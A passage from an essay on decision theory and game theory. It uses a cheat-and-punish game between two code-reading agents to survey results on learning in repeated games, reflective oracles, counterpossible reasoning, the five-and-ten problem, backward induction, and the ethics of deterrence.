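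B could instead list every possible program, since each is a finite string of symbols, and give each a positive probability. A's third program would then have a positive probability from the start. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, mention one such prior, the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description.

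However, an agent that computes the best response to all these programs at once usually needs more computing power than any of them has. If A and B both reason this way, each has allowed for every ordinary program but not for the other.

Game theorists met this problem when they studied whether players can learn to predict each other. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) is about players who repeat a game forever and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, the players eventually predict the course of play accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium. This condition on the priors is called a "grain of truth".

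Leike and colleagues illustrate it with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is always a strategy of the same kind, so two such players each have a grain of truth about the other. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider.

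*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proves that this difficulty is widespread. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are reasonably diverse and each player chooses a best response to their own beliefs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Both players are then mistaken, not just uncertain, even though they reason correctly.

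The working-paper version, Nachbar (1996), gives an example using matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses the coin each round, and gives each possibility some weight. One best response for the player who wants a match is to open with whichever side it thinks more likely, then keep playing whatever the opponent played in the first round. The player who wants a mismatch does the reverse. Neither strategy is among the three that the opponent considered.

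Suppose both players' priors lead them to play heads in the first round. From the second round on, the first player always plays heads and the second always plays tails, so the first loses every time. After two rounds, the first player has seen its opponent play heads once and tails once, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails". It becomes certain that its opponent is tossing a coin, and no run of tails can change that, because it has no other hypothesis left.

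Adding more strategies to the list doesn't remove the problem. In matching pennies, every strategy that doesn't randomise has a counterpart that beats it in every round. If such a strategy is a player's best response, the player must have been so sure of not meeting the counterpart that it could never learn to predict it. If the list leaves out the counterpart, it leaves out a simple variation of a strategy it includes. If the list includes the counterpart, the player either fails to predict it or has to respond with a more complicated strategy that isn't on the list. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the result to more general conditions.

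Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that this requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to predict opponents who are also playing well. In many games where the players want to coordinate, the troublesome counterpart hurts itself as much as its victim, so players can safely ignore it. Norman shows that learning can then succeed in many of the games covered by Nachbar's result, though not in matching pennies, where the counterpart profits. This doesn't help B much. A program that cheats a certain punisher also hurts itself, getting −3 instead of 0, so B would be ignoring the very opponent that might surprise it.

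Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the players' priors, or even that they use Bayes' rule. In their version of matching pennies, the players win prizes such as ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other values each prize. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If it expects its opponent to play heads with probability 0.127, for example, the values it places on the prizes must make heads and tails exactly equal at that probability. Those values could lie anywhere in a continuous range, but only finitely many predictions are possible given the history so far, so the chance of exact equality is zero.

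Both players therefore choose heads or tails outright in every round. If each could predict this, the one about to lose would switch, which would make the other's prediction false. Foster and Young prove that prediction also fails when the players plan ahead. In almost every round, one of them gives a substantial probability to an act its opponent is certain not to take. Unlike Nachbar's players, this player may have given the truth a positive probability, but it is persistently wrong about the odds.

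These results show that careful reasoning from a broad prior doesn't guarantee correct predictions, even with endless opportunities to learn. They don't show that B must misjudge A. The cheat-and-punish game has equilibria in which nobody randomises, so correct predictions can be stable.

Reading each other's decision procedures doesn't provide a general guarantee either. Nachbar's working paper discusses a line of work, associated with Ken Binmore, in which each player in a one-shot game submits a procedure that receives a description of the other's procedure and returns an act. In matching pennies, no procedure gives a best response to every possible opponent, and the same may be true in some games that have equilibria without randomising. David Canning showed that restricting which procedures are allowed avoids the problem in many games of this second kind. But if a game has several equilibria,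 the restriction already contains a rule for choosing among them. In the cheat-and-punish game, a list of allowed procedures that ensured A and B understood each other would already settle whether A cheats.

### Reflective oracles

A class of programs can include the best responses to its own members if the programs can use a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that solves problems no ordinary program can solve in general. Given a program, an input and a probability, a reflective oracle reports whether the program will output 1 on that input with more than that probability. The program may use the same oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

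A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output whichever is less likely according to the oracle's answer. A reflective oracle avoids a contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the query, and here it gives each answer half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so neither answer is wrong.

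Leike and colleagues prove that the class of programs with access to such an oracle includes every ordinary program that always gives an answer. It also includes a best response to any prior over the class, provided an ordinary program can approximate that prior from below. Two such agents can therefore each give the other a positive probability. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that the earlier paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a variant, the "reflective universal inductor", for agents that also have to predict themselves.

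Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this class because it assumes that for every strategy that randomises, the class also contains a suitable deterministic one. Some strategies in the oracle's class randomise in ways that no deterministic member can match. Foster and Young's argument fails because it requires payoffs that can vary by any real number, whereas this class is a list whose members all have positive probability. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value.

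The first premise is therefore achievable in theory, but B would still have trouble using it. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. A program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but can't tell when it is close enough. Both players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They suggest it might be a reasonable assumption for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is much less reasonable for A and B, who meet once and may have nothing in common.

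A grain of truth also isn't enough for learning if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe agents with "dogmatic" priors, who expect disaster if they ever depart from a particular policy. Such an agent may assign the truth some probability but never try anything that would reveal it. In their example, two players in matching pennies follow fixed sequences forever, although each could do better by changing.

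One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, then picks again. This makes the players experiment enough to approach an equilibrium. B meets A only once, so it can't experiment this way. In a one-shot game, a grain of truth mainly ensures that B still has a hypothesis it hasn't ruled out if A cheats.

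### Displayed code and unfinished proofs

The second premise, that B is certain only of what it has proved, is hard to apply to A because proofs concern programs and A is a physical system running one. B may prove that the displayed code never cheats a punisher, but it can't prove in the same way that this code will determine A's choice. The displayed code may be a forgery, A's owner may have changed the program since, or a hardware fault may make the program do something its code doesn't allow.

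Suppose that, of every 100 agents displaying this code, 95 run it and 5 run a program that always cheats. Once B has proved that the displayed code never cheats a punisher, it should still put the chance that A cheats at 5 per cent. B could try to reduce that figure by inspecting the hardware or asking someone it trusts to certify the program, but this evidence could also mislead it. B learns nothing from such evidence if A can fake all of it perfectly.

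B makes an error if it adds "A runs the displayed code" to its axioms. It will then end up certain that A won't cheat, even if every later step is valid. In the 2009 exchange, one objector imagined B mistaking A for a different program, and that B had made this kind of assumption. The reply that B should have remained uncertain is correct here. B can follow the second premise by treating the identity of A's program as an observation that might be wrong.

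If B doesn't have time to finish analysing A, it has to act on an estimate, like a chess player who can't work out the best move. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, describing uncertainty in chess as "uncertainty introduced into a perfectly certain environment by inability" to compute. Acting on an estimate isn't an error in itself. B can be 97 per cent confident that A will leave it alone, choose its policy on that basis, and still allow for the other 3 per cent.

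But B also has to decide which possibilities to estimate. Simon listed not knowing all the alternatives as a separate limit on rational choice, and argued that it tends to merge with the inability to compute. If B never considers that A might treat large gains differently from small ones, that possibility affects B's choice no more than if B had given it a probability of zero. An agent with limited time may therefore follow the second premise, never declaring anything certain without a proof, and still violate the first. Giving a small weight to "none of these" helps, but B then has to decide what "none of these" predicts, and there may be no time to do that well.

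### Trusting the proof system

The third premise requires B's proof system to be sound, which is a stronger condition than consistency. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation, but it can prove something false. For example, we could add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but Peano arithmetic can't refute it, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency. The enlarged system is therefore consistent too.

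If B reasoned in this system, it could be certain of something false about A without making a faulty inference or ever deriving a contradiction. Suppose B always relents, and A is the version that leaves B alone if Peano arithmetic proves that B would punish cheating, and otherwise cheats. B's false axiom implies that Peano arithmetic proves everything, including that B would punish. B therefore proves that A will find such a proof and leave B alone. But no such proof exists, so A cheats.

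No sensible designer would choose that axiom, but B can't fully check its system using that system alone. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system with clearly specified axioms that can express enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove its own soundness either. B could prove its system's consistency in a stronger system, but would then have to trust the stronger one. So by the second premise's standard, B can never be certain that the third premise is true.

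The third premise can still be true, because a system can be sound without being able to prove its own soundness, and there is no serious reason to doubt Peano arithmetic. The theorem only prevents B from using the argument to certify itself as free of error. In practice, a bug in the software that checks B's proofs is a much more likely source of false certainty than a flaw in Peano arithmetic. B can allow for such bugs by giving slightly less than full confidence to anything it has proved, but it then loses the certainty that the second premise allows.

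### Using a conclusion without updating on it

The participant who denied that algorithms should be mistaken went further, arguing that UDT has no logical certainties because it doesn't update, even on logical conclusions. The objector replied that UDT must be certain of some logical facts, and that B would be in trouble if it ignored what it had calculated about A's response. The first participant again answered that the conclusion should be an input to B's policy.

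To see how this works, suppose B has yet to analyse A's program. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the analysis will show that A is deterred by punishment, and a 10 per cent chance that it will show that A always cheats. Assume that the analysis is reliable and that a deterred A correctly predicts B's response, including the effect of B's analysis. B can compare three policies before it begins:

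| B's policy if A cheats | If A is deterred (90%) | If A always cheats (10%) | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relent | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Always punish | 0 | −4 | −0.4 |
| Punish unless the analysis shows that A always cheats | 0 | −3 | −0.3 |

The third policy is best here because it uses the result of the analysis. The comparison takes A's program as given, so it leaves out the possibility that this policy would encourage someone to submit a program that always cheats. But it does show that a B that doesn't update can still use what it learns.

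The policy also covers the case where the analysis shows that A is deterred but A cheats anyway. If B had instead added "A will not cheat" to its axioms, observing A cheat would contradict them, and B could then prove anything, including that punishing A does B no harm. B needs a definite response to this case even if it never happens, because when A is deterred, it decides whether to cheat by working out how B would respond. If B's reasoning breaks down in this case, B may not deter A.

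The objector was still right that B needs some logical certainties. To choose among the policies, B has to accept that −0.3 is more than −0.4, along with the arithmetic behind those figures. It also has to assign probabilities to different results of an analysis it hasn't done yet, though only one result is logically possible. A logical inductor could supply these probabilities, but they would depend on how long it had been running. B therefore has to treat some conclusions as settled and others as inputs to its policy, and UDT as Dai formulated it doesn't specify which.

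## What should the punisher conclude when the opponent does what it had ruled out?

Suppose B has studied both programs and is certain of three things:

1. A correctly predicts how B would respond to cheating.
2. A cheats only if it predicts that B will relent.
3. B punishes cheating.

It follows that A won't cheat. B then receives the input "A has cheated", which contradicts the three beliefs taken together. B has to give up at least one of them, or else deny that the cheating has really happened. Logic alone doesn't settle which, and B's reasons for punishing depend on the answer:

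| What B concludes | B's payoff if it punishes | B's payoff if it relents |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted B wrongly | −4 | −3 |
| A cheats whatever it predicts | −4 | −3 |
| B does not in fact punish | (does not arise) | −3 |
| The cheating is only part of A's prediction | 0 | −3 |

If A predicted wrongly, it may have read an old copy of B's program, or run out of time and guessed. Its choice then didn't depend on what B really does, so punishing A lowers B's payoff by 1 and gains nothing. The same is true if A cheats no matter what it predicts.

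B could also conclude that it won't punish, so that A was right about B and B was wrong about itself. But B is still choosing whether to punish, and its choice will make that conclusion true or false. If B reasons "A is never wrong and A has cheated, so I must be about to relent", it lets A's move determine its choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the general point that a predictor can control an agent by choosing which prediction to reveal, but only among predictions that the agent would then fulfil. Nobody can tell a correct prediction to an agent that always does the opposite of what it is told. By cheating, A in effect tells B that B will relent, and an accurate A can't tell that to a B that would punish.

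### Being run inside the prediction

In the last row of the table, B can keep all three beliefs. A may find out how B responds by running B's program on the input "A has cheated", and B may be that run. If so, the real A hasn't moved yet, and will cheat if B relents but not if B punishes. B can't tell this run from one that follows real cheating, because both receive the same input.

Suppose B assigns probability q to being inside A's prediction and 1 − q to A having really cheated. Punishing then gives B an expected payoff of −4(1 − q), while relenting gives −3 in both cases, so punishing is better if q is above 1/4. Even a CDT agent can accept this argument, because inside the prediction its output causes A's choice. The probability q may be high, because an accurate A that runs a punisher's program never goes on to cheat it, so the punisher sees cheating only in the prediction.

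This explanation isn't always available. A may have proved what B does without running it, and then B can't be a run inside A's prediction. B must also care about the real B's payoff while it is inside the prediction. If B found some sign of which run it was in, such as the time on a clock, it would do best to punish in the prediction and relent in reality. A would then mispredict B unless A could reproduce the sign.

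### Why ordinary reasoning gives no answer

Bayes' rule doesn't help B choose among these explanations, because B had given cheating a probability of 0. Logic doesn't help either, because if B keeps all its beliefs and adds that A really cheated, it can prove both that punishing is better and that relenting is better.

B has the same problem even when it asks in advance what would happen if A cheated. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and on the standard theory all counterpossibles are true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so couldn't have been fish. On the standard theory, it is true both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave just as they do. In the same way, if B's beliefs make cheating impossible, B can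 conclude both that it would gain by punishing and that it would lose.

An agent has to consider impossible cases. A deterministic program produces only one output for a given input, so its other options are logically impossible, but it still has to compare them. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* illustrates this with two copies of one program in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A copy that uses CDT holds the other's act fixed while varying its own, so it considers outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, makes the same point about deliberation in general, which requires reasoning about situations the agent knows will never arise.

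### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning from a false supposition can lead an agent to choose badly even if it has no false beliefs. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take either $5 or $10. In the informal version on the wiki page *5-and-10*, the agent reasons that it always takes the larger sum, so if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger sum, and it therefore takes the $5.

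Demski and Garrabrant present a formal version. The agent knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays the agent whatever amount it takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

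1. Suppose there is a proof of P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's proof system can verify this.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P.

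The agent therefore takes the $5. Everything it has proved is true, including "if I take $10, I get $0", but that statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thought doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent makes the statement true by acting on it.

B can make the same mistake. Suppose B punishes unless it finds a proof that relenting is better, and A correctly predicts B and responds as before. B would get 0 by punishing and −3 by relenting. Let P be "if B relents, it gets −3, and if B punishes, it gets −4". If P had a proof, B would find it and relent, A would cheat, and B would get −3. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because B doesn't punish. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so B relents. The false comparison looks sensible because −4 is what B would get by punishing an A that had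 really cheated.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that their example depends on which act is the default. If B instead relents by default and punishes only if it finds a proof that punishing is better, it finds a genuine proof and punishes. They also consider an agent that searches the shortest proofs first and acts on the first comparison it proves. In the simple problem this agent takes the $10, because the correct comparison has a very short proof. But if the environment's code is more complicated, the correct proof gets longer, while the spurious proof may stay short. B's environment includes all of A's program, so B can't count on the correct proof being shorter.

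Making the agent slightly uncertain often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that problem. Uncertainty about its own acts may also give it absurd expectations. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too, so it keeps going left.

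A critic quoted on the page *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* thinks the problem arises only because designers use the "if" of formal logic in place of the "if" in "if I had taken the $10". This is plausible, since the third step of the proof depends on that substitution. But B still needs a different "if" that works for options it knows it won't take, which people seem to have. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone might think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5, and still see that taking it would be worse.

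### Fixing a response to an impossible input

A participant in the 2009 exchange explained why TDT handles Parfit's hitchhiker but has trouble with B's case. When the hitchhiker arrives in town, what he sees fits his belief that the driver can read him. What B sees contradicts its belief that A's choice depends on B's response. Once B updates, it may conclude that there was no such dependence and so no reason to punish. The participant added that TDT guarantees the best result only if the payoff depends on the decision the agent actually makes. B's payoff can also depend on what it would have done in other circumstances.

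With UDT, B can choose its response to "A has cheated" without explaining how A could have cheated. The forum post *A Short Note on UDT* stresses that UDT assigns outputs to inputs, not to situations. A driver who predicts perfectly never takes a man to town if the man would refuse to pay, so it is contradictory to suppose that a man who would refuse is in town. But the driver can still ask what the man's decision procedure returns when it receives the information that he is in town. A program must respond to any input somehow, even if it only crashes. A can therefore predict B's response to "A has cheated", and B can choose that response, although both are certain that B will never receive this input.

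In an earlier discussion of the same idea, *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?*, a commenter objected that one can also reason about impossible situations directly. An agent in such a situation may see nothing to show that it is impossible. If the agent always concluded that its situation was possible, it would be wrong in the impossible ones, and the mistake could matter if a real predictor was working out what it would do there. This extends the argument about being run inside the prediction to cases where A only reasons about B. B may never experience being cheated, but it should still choose its response as if the response mattered, because A's choice depends on it.

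The doubt about UDT in the 2009 exchange still applies. If B proves that an A whose choice depends on B could never cheat it, B might calculate that its response to cheating makes no difference, and so have no reason to prefer punishing. One participant suggested that B may have to use A's logical uncertainty instead of its own. A hasn't finished predicting B, so A still has to consider what B would do if cheated, and B's response matters there. The participant called the issue complicated and didn't develop the suggestion.

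UDT has to compare what would follow from each of B's outputs, which exposes it to the five-and-ten problem. If B has already proved that it returns "punish", then "B returns 'relent'" is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false supposition. So although UDT gives B a way to handle impossible inputs, it still needs a theory of impossible outputs, which Dai's formulation doesn't supply.

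Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A realistic agent sometimes has to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make every decision for it. If A's program does something B had never imagined, B may already have a response to cheating in general, but it chose that response without considering this kind of opponent.

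### Trembling hands and ranked hypotheses

Game theorists often deal with impossible events by treating them as improbable. In 1975 Selten proposed giving every act a small chance of happening by mistake, as if the player's hand trembled, and looking for policies that remain best replies as this chance shrinks towards zero. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, applies the same idea to beliefs. Players' beliefs, even at points that play never reaches, must be the limit of what Bayes' rule would give them as the chance of mistakes shrinks towards zero. Their policies must also be best given those beliefs.

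B can explain the cheating as a tremble, meaning that A intended to leave B alone but cheated by mistake. This explanation barely changes B's beliefs about the programs. But the mistake doesn't depend on B's policy, so B has no reason to punish it once it has happened. In the ordinary game, where A can't read B's code, both of these refinements select "cheat, never punish".

*If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?* tries the same repair on Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and gives the man a lift if it is 1, regardless of her prediction. It then makes sense to ask what a man who never pays would do in town. If A similarly cheats one time in 10,000 regardless of its prediction, and otherwise predicts perfectly, B loses an average of 0.0004 with a policy of punishing and 3 with a policy of relenting. But an agent might want to treat a perfect predictor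 differently from a nearly perfect one, so an answer for one may be wrong for the other.

An agent could also tremble on purpose, occasionally choosing at random so that it learns what its other options lead to. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can mislead the agent, using the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might turn out well, because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't think such a rare event is worth punishing, but a settled policy of stealing would keep the applicant from being hired. B could make the opposite error and undervalue a policy of punishing. If B usually relents and punishes only in rare experiments, A still cheats, and B learns that punishing lowers its payoff by 1 and deters nobody, without ever seeing the benefit of punishing reliably.

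*The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger 2001) describes two extensions of probability theory that don't rely on mistakes. One of them, a conditional probability system, specifies what a player would believe after each possible observation, including those it expects never to make. B could be certain that A will leave it alone and still believe that, if A cheats, there is a 70 per cent chance that A misread B's code and a 30 per cent chance that A always cheats. B has to specify these figures separately rather than derive them from Bayes' rule.

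A lexicographic probability system ranks hypotheses instead. The player treats its primary hypothesis as infinitely more likely than its secondary one, but rules out neither. It compares policies under the primary hypothesis and uses the secondary one only to break ties. Suppose B's primary hypothesis is that A will leave it alone, whatever B's policy is, and its secondary hypothesis is that A will cheat. Punishing and relenting both give 0 under the primary hypothesis, so B turns to the secondary one, where relenting is better because it gives −3 and punishing gives −4. If the primary hypothesis is instead that A reads B's policy and responds to it, punishing gives 0 and relenting gives −3, so B chooses punishing without using the secondary hypothesis.

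Both systems let B hold coherent beliefs after A cheats, but neither determines which beliefs B should hold.

### The backward induction paradox

Game theorists met the same problem in games where players can't read each other's code. The best-known example is the Centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In a short version that Brandenburger discusses, Ann starts with two stacks of coins, worth $2 and $1. She can take the larger and leave Bob the smaller, or pass. If she passes, the larger stack grows to $4, and Bob can take it, leaving Ann $1. If he passes too, the smaller stack grows to $3. Ann can then take $4 and leave Bob $3, or pass, which ends the game with $6 for Bob and $3 for her.

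Under backward induction, which works back from the end of the game, Ann would take $4 at her last turn. Bob would therefore take $4 at his, since passing would bring him only $3. Ann would foresee this and take $2 at once. In laboratory experiments, however, people often pass.

The argument relies on what Bob would do if Ann passed. But if the argument is sound, a rational Ann doesn't pass, so Bob would have seen something that it rules out. According to *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), he might then suspect that Ann is irrational, that she doesn't believe he is rational, or that she doesn't believe he thinks she is rational. If Bob now thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Ann will pass again, he does better to pass. And if Ann expects him to reason this way, she has a good reason to pass in the first place.

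Backward induction seems to require players to expect rational play at every later point, even at points that only irrational play could reach. Binmore, Reny, Bicchieri, and Pettit and Sugden each made a version of this objection, as *Grappling With the Centipede* records. That paper defends backward induction for games in which the move it recommends always ends the game. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* replies to Pettit and Sugden that players needn't believe they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they don't believe they will be irrational.

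Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, uses an example game to argue that it can be rational to depart from subgame-perfect play, even if everyone's rationality is common belief at the start. Common belief means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. He shows that at least one possible course of play would end this common belief. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proves that the first player takes the money at once if it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at the points they reach. The two results are compatible because Aumann's assumption concerns the points that play reaches, while Reny's argument depends on what players would believe after a move that their initial beliefs rule out.

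Brandenburger gives an example in which Ann makes a mistake by ignoring those later beliefs. Bob is certain that Ann will take the money at once, so he expects the same payoff whether his own policy is to take or to pass. Ann knows this and is certain that he will pass, so she passes too. With ordinary probabilities, both players count as rational and there is common belief that they are. But Bob gave probability 0 to Ann passing, and now that she has, his choice does affect his payoff. Ann should have considered how Bob would respond to being surprised. Brandenburger reports that if the players have lexicographic beliefs, so that Bob already has a secondary hypothesis, common belief in rationality does make Ann take the money at once.

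Theorists have proposed different rules for which beliefs a surprised player should give up. In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea 2004), players keep believing that their opponents choose optimally, and change their beliefs about what the opponents want as little as possible. B would therefore conclude that A values the gain more, or minds the punishment less, than B had thought. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) use "strong belief", which means keeping a belief for as long as it is consistent with what the player has observed. A player who strongly believes that the opponent is rational looks for beliefs the opponent could hold that would make the surprising move sensible. B would then conclude that A cheated because A expected B to relent.

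This second rule can change the outcome of a game. In another of Brandenburger's examples, Ann can end the game at once with $2 each. If she passes, Bob can end it with $1 each or pass back to her, and she then chooses between $3 each and nothing. If Ann passes up the $2, Bob should infer that she is aiming for the $3. But suppose Bob has considered only an Ann who is certain that he will end the game. For her, passing is irrational whatever she plans to do next, so Bob may expect her to choose nothing. He would therefore end the game, and Ann, expecting this, takes the $2. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this by including every belief the players could have, so that Bob can always find one that explains Ann's move if any does.

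Stalnaker (1998) concludes in *Belief revision in games* that, in general, whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. In the Centipede, Bob's policy matters because Ann may move again. In the ordinary cheat-and-punish game, A has no further move, so B relents whichever explanation it accepts. But if A can read B's code, it can also read how B responds to surprises. If B would respond to any cheating by concluding that A can't be deterred, and would then relent, A can bring about that conclusion by cheating.

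## Is it rational to carry out a punishment that has failed to deter?

Suppose B is now sure that A has cheated. Punishing A would lower B's payoff from −3 to −4, and nobody else will learn of it. B may still have one reason to punish, which is that it was in B's interest to be the sort of agent that punishes cheating. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers began debating whether this is a good reason, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, even if its readiness to retaliate had been its best protection.

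### Intentions that are wrong to act on

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a superpower that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. If it bluffs, its rival will probably find out through leaks or spies. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent civilians and might destroy the human race, so the superpower would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

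Kavka argues that in such a case it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. Philosophers from Aquinas to Kant seem to have assumed that it is wrong to intend a wrong act, which fits ordinary cases. If a man plans a murder and fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, because it usually has no other important effects. But a deterrent intention is meant to change what someone else does, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens. A person can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

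Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, however useful it would be, and calls such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". An agent that didn't accept the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive wouldn't be good, and one that accepted them but was still disposed to retaliate wouldn't be rational. The agent could pledge to retaliate, but that would only be trying to form the intention.

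The same puzzle arises for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. If A can read B's intentions, B does best by intending to punish, but carrying out the punishment would still lower B's payoff.

### From rational intentions to rational acts

David Gauthier, who proposed the "constrained maximiser", argued in his 1984 article "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" that retaliating can be rational after all. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

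1. It is rational to form an intention if forming it maximises one's expected utility.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate does this, because it will probably prevent the attack.
3. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
4. Retaliating must therefore be rational, even though it doesn't maximise expected utility once the attack has happened.

Kavka also accepts something like the third step, but he concludes the opposite, that a rational agent can't form the intention because retaliating is irrational. Gauthier's argument can look like wishful thinking, since it would be useful if retaliating were rational, and the argument infers from this that it is. MacIntosh suggests in its defence that rationality may differ from truth in this respect. If "rational" just means whatever best serves an agent's aims, the usefulness of being disposed to retaliate could bear on whether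 retaliating is rational. Gauthier holds that an agent should choose the dispositions that best serve its aims and then act on them, instead of choosing each act by that standard.

Suppose that B's intention to punish reduces the chance that A will cheat from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. B's expected payoff is then −0.4 instead of −3. Gauthier would say that if A cheats anyway, B has no reason to change its mind, because it took this risk into account when it formed the intention.

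Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees that forming the intention can be rational, but denies that this makes retaliating rational. Forming the intention and retaliating are two different acts, and Lewis judges each on its own merits. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, says that Kavka and Lewis treat the two questions as logically independent. Dworkin agrees with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

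Gauthier objects that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that the policy doesn't require those acts. To deter an attack, a country needs only to intend to retaliate, and the country never retaliates if the policy succeeds.

Lewis also considers a better argument for Gauthier's side. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so a person who makes himself intend to retaliate must also give himself some desire that retaliating would satisfy. It would then be rational to retaliate to satisfy that desire. Lewis replies that retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with the person's other desires.

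Kavka and Lewis thought that genuine cases of this kind would be rare. A country can often deter an attack by bluffing, by making retaliation automatic, or by leaving its response uncertain. The cheat-and-punish game is a purer example than nuclear deterrence because B can't bluff if A reads the code that will make B's decision.

Mark Vorobej raised a different objection, which MacIntosh discusses. Even if an act is rational whenever it comes from the best disposition to have, the best disposition changes after the attack. A disposition to retaliate may prevent an attack, but once the attack has happened the disposition can only do harm, so the agent should drop it. Gauthier replied that the agent had already allowed for the possibility that deterrence would fail, and shouldn't count it twice. But MacIntosh points out that the agent accepted this risk in return for a chance of deterring the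 attack, and that chance has gone.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit tests Gauthier's view with Your Fatal Threat, a case about the person who receives the threat. Two people live on a desert island, and both are transparent, meaning that neither can hide what they are disposed to do. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him, and he tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other can protect his freedom only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats, however bad the consequences. This should work, because a threat-fulfiller gains nothing by threatening someone he knows will ignore him. But in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

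Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational to refuse, although it was rational to become a threat-ignorer. He distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's principle, which differ in what makes it rational to act on a disposition:

- **Expected benefit.** The agent acquired the disposition because it reasonably believed that doing so would make its life go better.
- **Overall benefit.** The agent still has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better.
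- **Present benefit.** The agent has reason to believe that having the disposition is making its life go better now.

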